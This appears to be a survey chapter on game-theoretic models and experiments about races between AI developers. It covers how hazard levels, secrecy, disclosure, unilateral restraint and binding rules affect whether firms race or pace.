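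Some safety work benefits outsiders but makes the product worse for the buyer. Training a model to refuse to help with crimes protects possible victims, but a customer who wants that help would prefer a model without the training. The market rewards preventing extreme harms even less, and Tsoy explicitly leaves catastrophic risks out of the economic model. Gan's shared hazard fits those risks better.

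AI companies do some safety work that few paying customers would notice if it were missing. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to prevent them. But when one company's failure makes people distrust AI in general, its rivals lose customers too, so each company has too little reason to protect that trust.

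Customers can therefore push a company to make its product more reliable at the same time as rivals push it to hurry research whose worst risks fall on everyone. A better record on everyday errors is weak evidence of how well the company handles those risks, and could even add to them if it leads customers to give the system more independence.

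## When racing developers can slow down

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses its safety or speed once and sticks to it whatever its rivals do. Real developers can watch each other, speeding up when a rival pulls ahead and slowing down when a rival slows down. Whether this lets them slow down without an outside rule depends mainly on how dangerous the technology is and what each developer expects to happen if it waits.

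### Racing against a rising safety threshold

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms each gain one unit of capability per unit of time at full speed and none during a pause. A safety threshold, the highest capability that researchers and institutions can handle without danger, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the firm's existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

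A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A profit that grows at rate G, with a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ (the rate at which disasters strike), is worth

1 / (r + λ − G)

per unit of today's profit. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, this formula leads to the main result in two steps.

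Suppose first that the firms both start on the threshold and always make the same choice. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard λ. If both pace, staying exactly on the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no hazard. They do better by racing when the extra growth, (1 − g)(α − β), exceeds λ.

Now suppose that one firm is slightly ahead, on the threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader races too, its profit grows at α − β and it faces the hazard. If it slows to speed g, its profit grows at gα − β, and there is no danger until the rival catches up. Slowing down reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is more than in the first case because the rival's capability keeps growing at full speed and reducing the leader's profit.

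The two costs separate three regions. The middle column uses Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Hazard λ | In the example | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Race. They cannot pace forever from a level start. |
| Between the two | 0.5 to 1.0 | Race or pace. Both are equilibria. |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pace. Racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. |

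In these equilibria, a firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard grow with the distance above the threshold. They then use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

In their example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. Each firm's value is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 if both pace and 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.345 if both race. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but each may still race if it expects the other to.

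A less dangerous technology can lead to a worse outcome. With a hazard of 0.3, racing together is worth 0.435, so the firms race and face a 26 percent chance of disaster per unit of time. With a hazard of 0.9, they might pace and face no risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, and would pace at lower hazards if they also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

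Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the boundaries fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a hazard of 0.9 moves into the region where pacing is the only equilibrium. Labs in Gan's model respond to better safety research by speeding up, but in this model they gain less from exceeding the threshold when it rises faster.

### When a leader waits for its rival

In the same example, the leader starts on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value of slowing down for that time depends on what the follower does next.

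| Leader's choice | Follower's behavior after drawing level | Leader's payoff per unit of initial profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Never draws level | 0.3448 |
| Wait, then pace | Paces | 0.3699 |
| Wait, then race | Keeps racing | 0.3396 |

Against a follower that always races, a leader that waits gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and it does slightly better by racing. Waiting loses the leader only about 0.005 if the follower races and gains it about 0.025 if the follower paces, so waiting is worthwhile if the leader thinks the chance that the follower will pace is above roughly 17 percent.

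A leader that is further ahead gives up more profit by waiting, because the follower takes longer to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a follower that is willing to pace, a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is below about 0.29, where it earns up to 2.4 times as much as the follower. With a longer lead, it races forever.

Firms that have already passed the threshold face a similar limit. With the same hazard, two firms level with each other pause if they are at most about 0.06 above the threshold and race if they are further above it. If they pause, the threshold catches up within 0.12 units of time, during which the chance of disaster is 11 percent. When the hazard grows with distance, a leader above the threshold may also race a little further before pausing.

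The follower always races until it catches up with the leader. This adds no danger while it is behind, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability. If the follower also slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and would be less willing to wait.

Once the firms are level, the threat that both will race forever if either stops pacing can keep them both pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above that limit, the threat would not be credible. Cooperation between firms is not always safe, because when profits grow quickly enough relative to the discount rate and the hazard, the firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to develop above the threshold.

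This model is more hopeful than the ones before it because nobody has to enforce an agreement. But it assumes that firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no AI developer does.

### When the disaster drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy an artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes most or all of its value if the system is safe, and both bear the full cost if it causes a disaster.

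Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, and each player loses 100 in a disaster. If the system is safe, the player that deploys it gets its full value, V, and the other gets nothing. The player that deploys expects 0.8V − 20 − 10, and the other expects −20. Both have the same expected loss of 20 from a disaster, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever 0.8V exceeds 10, or equivalently when V exceeds 12.5.

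The leader would expect a gain only if V were above 37.5. The two players together would expect one only if V were above 62.5, because the disaster then counts twice. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, players would still deploy above 12.5, but the top of the region would rise from 37.5 to 262.5.

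A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has more reason to race. If a player thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's only with probability 0.7, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 10. That offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a system worth nothing to it. In this case, players deploy sooner when the potential disaster is larger. Tan argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing in this way.

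The cancellation holds only if a player is certain that its rival will deploy. Waiting is worth −20 if the rival deploys and 0 if nobody does. At V = 30, a player that deploys expects −6, so it should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 30 percent. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000, it should wait unless that chance is above 93 percent. The larger the disaster, the more certain a player must be that its rival will deploy before it should deploy too.

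Tan acknowledges that the model begins with the race under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given, not as something to deter. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, starts before the race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of moving first.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in Tan's, every disaster hits both competitors. But when Fudenberg and Koh's leader slows down, the danger stops for both firms until the follower catches up. When one of Tan's players holds back, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, so the danger stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also both keep earning while they pace, whereas Tan's second player gets little or nothing.

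The models also differ on whether a long lead lets a developer slow down. In Tan's model, the leader can slow down if it is sure that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. In the example, it can then wait until V reaches 37.5, since waiting doesn't lower its payoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more the further ahead it is, so slowing down always reduces its profit, and it keeps racing even when it is far ahead.

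Tan's assumptions fit the moment before a single deployment that would permanently decide the race. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits the years of successive releases leading up to it, because each firm has time to see what the other does and respond.

Tan proposes two ways of making players wait until deployment is worthwhile for both. The first is a penalty that only the deployer of an unsafe system pays. It would have to be twice what the disaster costs each player, or 200 in the example. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still delay deployment. The second is to share the prize. Giving the second player 40 percent of the value would raise the deployment point from 12.5 to 62.5.

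### When one developer holds back alone

A developer could also bind itself to go slower and hope that its rivals follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that ways of making such commitments can improve welfare "in some environments". According to the Harris School of Public Policy, their model implies that if one firm convincingly commits to more caution, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

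In the invented race that illustrated their model earlier, two firms each spend a third of their computing power on speed. Each has a 33.3 percent chance of winning safely, and the chance of disaster is also 33.3 percent. If one firm commits to spending only 28 percent on speed, its rival becomes more likely to win, so extra speed improves the rival's odds by a smaller proportion while reducing safety by as much as before. The rival's best response is to cut its own share to 31.9 percent.

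The firm that committed now has a 33.7 percent chance of winning safely, its rival has 36.3 percent, and the chance of disaster falls to 30.1 percent. Both firms are better off, although the rival gains more. The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do best to go back up to 33.0 percent. Self-interest also limits how far the firm will slow down. Binding itself to 10 percent would reduce the chance of disaster to 19 percent, but its own chance of a safe win would drop to 27 percent.

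In Gan's model of several AI labs, when one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up in response. Each rival is now more likely to win the prize. A month's lead also adds more percentage points to its chance of winning than before, which is a reason to speed up. But the rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, because its expected winnings are larger, which is a reason to slow down.

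The second effect is stronger when the prize is large. Gan shows that if one of n labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the value of the business that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times that value, so a small act of restraint by one lab doesn't change what the others do.

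Larger restraint by one lab makes the others slow down somewhat. The next table gives Gan's results when one of three labs limits its research and the other two respond as they like. Without any restraint, each lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into research, and the probability of disaster is 75 percent.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
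|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row shows the research share that would be best for the three labs jointly. A lab that adopts it alone removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard, which would lower the risk to about 61 percent if its rivals didn't react. The rivals slow down in response, which lowers the risk by another four percentage points.

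The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 percent. By Gan's payoff formula, it ends up about a fifth worse off than in the race, even though it is more likely to survive, while each rival ends up more than twice as well off. Under a rule that bound all three, every lab would be more than three times as well off as in the race. A purely self-interested lab would therefore want the rule but would not restrain itself first.

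In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last either. At the pace that is best for the labs jointly, another month of delay reduces each lab's cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percent, but a lab acting alone would accept that month only if the reduction were at least 8.3 percent. The pledge would have to be binding on every lab. A common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75 to 47 percent, a larger reduction than one lab achieves by holding back for years.

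Gan separates two reasons why the labs don't slow down by themselves. Speed helps a lab win the prize, and each lab bears only part of the hazard from its own research. Removing only the first reason would cut research from 50 to 0.33 percent and the risk to 12 percent. Removing only the second would cut research to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing either would slow the race greatly because their effects multiply.

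A common rule is also an agreement among competitors, so it raises antitrust questions. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of joint standards instead of banning them outright, and argues that rules on research speed should be kept separate from agreements on prices or output. A rule would also need enforcement, since a lab could improve its odds of winning by secretly speeding up.

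Anthropic recently and unilaterally delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and safety, according to a statement by Dario Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the statement a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination.

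### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is each one's best choice whatever the others do, and all of them would rather everyone held back than everyone raced. News reports often describe the labs this way, such as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that people who want their own country to race see a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being the only one to hold back. They dispute the payoff of 4, arguing that racing raises so many catastrophic risks, and that winning is so unlikely to bring complete domination, that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They accept that a country might be right to race if it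 were certain that its rival would, but they think such certainty is implausible. A country's own decision to race also makes its rival more likely to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, works out when racing stops being the best choice. If neither side builds a superintelligent AI, both get 0. If only one side builds it, that side wins or causes a disaster. Racing against a rival that has paused is then a gamble between victory and disaster, and it is a bad one if the probability of disaster is higher than

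W / (W + D),

where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that probability is 10 percent. At 99 times it is 1 percent. Above this level, each side does best by matching the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more.

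The formula leaves out how bad it is to lose, so the essay concludes that fear of a rival's victory can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear can still prevent cooperation. Suppose the payoff is 1 for winning, -1 for losing and -9 for a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. A side should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If the payoff for losing is -3, that threshold rises to 62 percent.

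The objection also depends on how much the decision-makers value winning. A reader of the essay pointed out that rapid progress might save a leader from dying of old age. If winning were as good as a disaster is bad, the probability of disaster would have to exceed 50 percent before mutual restraint became stable.

Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a test of both views, because the same payoffs can describe firms that choose their speed once and firms that can change it. Take the example again, with a constant hazard of 0.9, and suppose that each firm must choose at the start whether to pace or race forever. If one races and the other paces, the racer's profit grows at 1.5 and the other's doesn't grow at all, while both face the hazard. Using the formula 1/(r + λ − G), the payoffs are:

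| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would rather pace together than race each other. Under the formula, the same dilemma arises for every hazard in the middle region and for no others.

| Hazard in the example | If each firm chooses its speed once | If firms can watch each other and change speed |
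|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race, and both prefer it to pacing | Both race |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above 1.0 | Stag hunt | Pacing is possible, and racing in every situation is not an equilibrium |

In the lowest region, firms face no dilemma because they earn more by racing, though everyone else may lose by it. In the middle region, the critics are right if firms can respond to each other; otherwise, the usual description is right. A developer that must commit to a large training run months before it learns what its rivals are doing is closer to a firm that can't respond. Even when developers can respond, pacing is only one of two possible outcomes, and Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time.

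## What happens when rivals can see each other's progress

Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it usually makes the race safer in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the 2013 model, a leader that can see a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm from spreading true information. If they are right, AI companies may add to the danger when they publish benchmark scores. Later work suggests that the effect of secrecy depends on how much luck is involved in the race and on whether rivals see each other's capabilities or behavior.

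### Two effects of learning a rival's capability

In the two-player race modeled by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where luck affects who wins, learning a rival's capability can make a player more careful or less careful. Players who find they are far apart compete less, because a small cut in safety is unlikely to change the result. If they find they are close, they cut safety sharply, because a small cut may decide the race.

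Suppose two developers know that they are exactly level, and both choose safety s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth es, as in the 2013 model. The cut also costs it ε in the half of all races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = 2/(em), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With e = 0.9, level developers choose s = 0.56 at m = 4 but only 0.22 at m = 10.

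A developer that doesn't know its rival's capability has to choose a single safety level for all the rivals it might face, and that level changes less as the race becomes more decisive. The next table shows the model's solution for a developer in the middle of the capability range, with capability 0.72 when μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9.

| What the developer knows | Its safety at m = 4 | Its safety at m = 10 |
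|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Its rival is level with it | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Its rival is at the bottom of the range | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Its rival is at the top of the range | 0.44 | 0.19 |

At m = 4, a developer that learns its rival is level hardly changes its choice, while one that learns its rival is weak becomes much more careful. At m = 10, a developer that learns its rival is level cuts its safety almost in half. One that learns it is far behind cuts slightly more, but it wins only about one race in seven, so its carelessness rarely matters.

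### How large the hazard is

Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the overall probability of disaster for the same two values, μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Public information is safer until m reaches about 6, and private information is safer above that.

In the next table, the private and public figures for m = 4 and m = 7 come from *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a preliminary 2022 version of the analysis. The rest come from solving the same equations.

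| Decisiveness m | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| No luck | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

In this table, the risk differs by at most about six percentage points between private and public information. Decisiveness matters much more, since raising m from 4 to 20 increases the risk under public information by about 24 points. As in the 2013 model, the race is safest when players don't know even their own capabilities.

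The risk under public information is higher at m = 20 than in a race without luck. Without luck, the leader knows exactly how much safety it can maintain and still be sure of winning. When luck plays a small part, the leader might lose at that level of safety, so it gives up some more to make losing less likely.

In the last row, private and public information carry nearly the same risk under the formulas of the 2013 model because the chosen values happen to be close to the point where the two risks are equal. At e = 0.9 and without luck, public information is riskier than private information when μ is above about 1.44 and safer when μ is below that.

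The turning point at m = 6 depends on these values too. With μ = 3, where capability counts for more, the same equations already give a higher risk under public information at m = 4, about 19 percent compared with 10 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky "except under high decisiveness", but how high decisiveness must be depends on how much capability matters compared with haste.

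In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give a reason to doubt the 2013 result of Armstrong and colleagues. Leading AI labs regularly published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research, which the 2013 model would not predict. They think the labs did this because dangerous shortcuts are not worth the risk when the path to the technology is even moderately uncertain. But low enmity or a wide capability range would also explain the labs' behavior, and nobody knows how much the same labs would have spent on safety without rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

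When Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's safety as well as the winner's, the risk rises in all three information cases. Suppose nobody knows any capability, there is no luck, and μ and e are as before. Each player chooses s = 0.8 if only the winner's safety counts, but s = 0.44 if both count equally. In the second case, a player that takes care still bears the full loss of speed, but part of the benefit goes to its rival when the rival wins. Publishing capabilities does not remove this problem.

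### Sputnik and the missile race

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with episodes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the estimates were wrong. By then it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. On this reading, the United States wrongly believed it was behind because it could not see the Soviet Union's true position, and it took risks it might otherwise have avoided.

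The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates how a country can respond when it sees a close rival's progress. Each country already knew about the other's satellite program, but the United States had underestimated the Soviet one, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch, he gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

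These episodes fit the model loosely, but neither tests it. They show governments spending more and moving faster, but not that governments took less care, because the paper does not measure safety in either case. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

The later history of the missile race also fits badly with the model, in which a leader that discovers a wide gap relaxes. The United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

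The model's three information cases also don't cover Khrushchev's boast, because players either know a capability or don't, and can't lie about one. A claim that nobody can check may do more harm than silence. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its true capabilities.

### When a firm can race in secret

Fudenberg and Koh study secrecy by adding a deployment lag, L, to their model of two firms and a rising safety threshold. Each firm keeps a new capability internal for a time L before deploying it. Once deployed, the capability earns profits, adds to the risk and becomes visible to the rival. The firms start with equal capabilities, both are pacing, and both know this.

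A firm that secretly starts racing therefore has a period L before its rival can react, during which it builds a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

The example from the previous section shows when this is worth doing. It has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. All values are per unit of profit at the time the firm's choice first takes effect. If both firms pace, each gets 0.4.

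If one firm races in secret, its profit grows at α − βg = 1.5 until its rival finds out. Combined with the discount rate and the hazard, this makes the value of its profit stream shrink at a rate of 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. After the rival finds out, both race, profits grow at only 1, and the rate becomes 2.9. Racing in secret is therefore worth

B(L) = (1 − exp(−2.4L))/2.4 + exp(−2.4L)/2.9.

The firm's payoff from racing rises from 0.345 if the rival finds out at once to 0.417 if it never does. If L is the lag before the rival finds out, this payoff equals the 0.4 from pacing when exp(−2.4L) = 0.232. That gives L = 0.61, a limit Fudenberg and Koh call L*. With a longer lag, the firm does better by racing, and mutual pacing breaks down.

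At the limit, the secret racer builds a lead of 0.30. Once the rival starts racing too, that lead keeps the racer's profit 36 percent higher than if the two were level, as long as no disaster occurs. The model's time unit has no fixed length in months. For scale, a firm at full speed would multiply its profit by about 3.4 in 0.61 units if its rival stood still.

The limit depends strongly on how dangerous the technology is. The next table repeats the calculation for other constant hazards.

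| Hazard λ | Longest lag at which both firms can pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

At a hazard of 1, racing is worth at most 1/(1.5 + 1) = 0.4 even if the rival never finds out, so firms have no reason to race in secret. Seeing the rival's progress therefore matters only for hazards between 0.5 and 1.0, where racing and pacing are both possible when there is no lag.

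A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The model also assumes that an internal system is harmless until the firm deploys it. If the system could cause a disaster before deployment, racing in secret would be less attractive to the firm, but a firm that did so anyway could cause harm before its rival noticed.

### Position and conduct

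These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two models differ in what information is hidden. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a player may not know how capable its rival is. Each player chooses its safety level only once, so it can use knowledge of its rival's capability only to judge what it would gain by cutting safety. Its rival cannot see the cut and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a lag, the firms know each other's starting positions but cannot immediately see whether the rival is still pacing. Seeing this sooner helps because a firm that expects a quick response has less to gain from racing.

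When two developers know they are equally far along, both become careless if the race is decisive and neither can respond to what the other does. They can still proceed at a careful pace if each can soon see whether the other has sped up and the hazard is high enough.

Public benchmarks mostly show rivals' relative positions. A score shows how strong a model was at release but reveals little about what its developer is training now, so rivals may learn that they are close without learning whether one of them has started to race. Frequent releases help by making the scores less out of date.

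Whether publishing scores is wise also depends on how AI progress happens. *Information Hazards in AI Races* suggests that the race could be highly decisive if developers can build transformative AI by training known methods with ever more computing power. In that case, hiding performance is the better policy in its model. If progress depends on new ideas, luck matters more and openness is more likely to help. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that disclosure could help identify developers too far behind to win, so that others can offer them technology or payments to stay out of the race.

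Developers also choose what to publish, whereas both models fix what each player can see. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that publishing results brings a company prestige and attention, which help it raise money, but also helps its competitors. Companies have less reason to publish weak results, so public scores may overstate their progress.

**Published weights** show a developer's position in the race more reliably than scores do, because rivals can run the model and test it themselves. Rivals can also check some of its conduct, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. But the weights do not show whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model, so rivals may still learn of its progress late. Publishing weights also gives rivals the model's capabilities, which changes the gap between developers as well as what they know about it.

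Verification can reveal firms' conduct directly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). In their model, this shortens or removes the lag before rivals learn of that progress.

An evaluator could support pacing by reporting only whether each firm has departed from the agreed pace, without publishing capability scores. The strategy that sustains pacing in the example requires a firm to know only this about its rival. Such a report would reveal less about a firm's position than a benchmark does, but a firm that learns its rival is keeping to the safety threshold also learns roughly how capable the rival is.

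However, rivals that can check each other's speed may not be able to check each other's precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only their speed, while in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, players choose only their precautions. An evaluator might be able to confirm that a company has not started a large training run, but not whether it has tested its existing models thoroughly. The company could then keep to the agreed pace while cutting its safety work, and its rivals would have no way to respond.

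## Tests with people, language models and past races

Almost all the results so far come from mathematical models in which developers know their payoffs and choose the best response. Real competitors may copy each other or ignore a risk that ought to stop them. Researchers can't rerun the AI race to check, so they have tested people and language models in a simplified version of it. Economists have also studied scientists racing to make the same discovery.

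### A race in which success spreads

Both experiments use a race from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which two developers advance toward a goal. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs 1 and moves it one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it faster, by 1.5 steps in the main example. The two share revenue of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to reach the goal wins 10,000. A developer that always works unsafely loses everything with probability p, and one that does so half the time loses everything with probability p/2.

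Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The higher the other's payoff, the more likely it is to do so. Strategies that earn more therefore spread, even if no developer works out which strategy is best.

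When the goal is near, the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. If the prize is worth 1, two safe developers finish together and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers also share the prize but finish 1.5 times as fast, so in the time a safe developer needs to finish, each earns 0.75 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that a disaster wipes out an unsafe developer's gains. When p is above 33 percent, both developers are therefore better off if both are safe.

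Safety spreads only at a much higher risk. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 1.5 × (1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, being safe earns 0.25 on average and rushing earns 1.125 × (1 − p), so being safe earns more only when p is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, rushing spreads even though developers would earn more if they were all safe. Han and colleagues argue that regulation should target this range, because below it developers as a group earn more by rushing, and above it they become safe without a rule.

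Adding developers widens the range. The lower limit stays at 33 percent, but the same calculation, which treats every mix of safe and unsafe rivals as equally likely, gives an upper limit of 88 percent for three developers and 94 percent for five. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer. The fastest developer always wins, as in the Armstrong model, so a single unsafe competitor leaves the safe ones with nothing.

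If the goal is very far away, revenue along the way matters more than the prize, and safe strategies usually spread. Han and colleagues find that developers can then be more cautious than is best for them as a group, and suggest that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

In a fully connected population, any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks where each races only against its neighbors. On a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbors, the results were almost the same as in the fully connected population. On a scale-free network, where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe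 development became less common in almost every setting. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on its few best-connected members. That conclusion fits firms that compete in many separate markets. If the leading AI developers are all in one race against each other, the fully connected population describes them better, and the reduction in unsafe development disappears.

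Evolutionary models also need many races, so that developers can see which strategies succeed. A handful of companies in a single race for advanced AI would have few finished races to learn from.

### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had chosen.

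If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A Safe choice moved a player one step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

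A player who won or tied then risked losing everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. The next table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
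|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the other player does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by matching the other, and both do far better if both always play Safe. But players could also mix their choices. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, playing Unsafe in one round out of nine adds only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and it raises expected earnings from 59 to 99. Players therefore have a strong incentive to play Unsafe once in all three versions.

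After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. A participant's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict how often that person played Unsafe.

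The difference between the 10 percent version and the other two is weaker evidence than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

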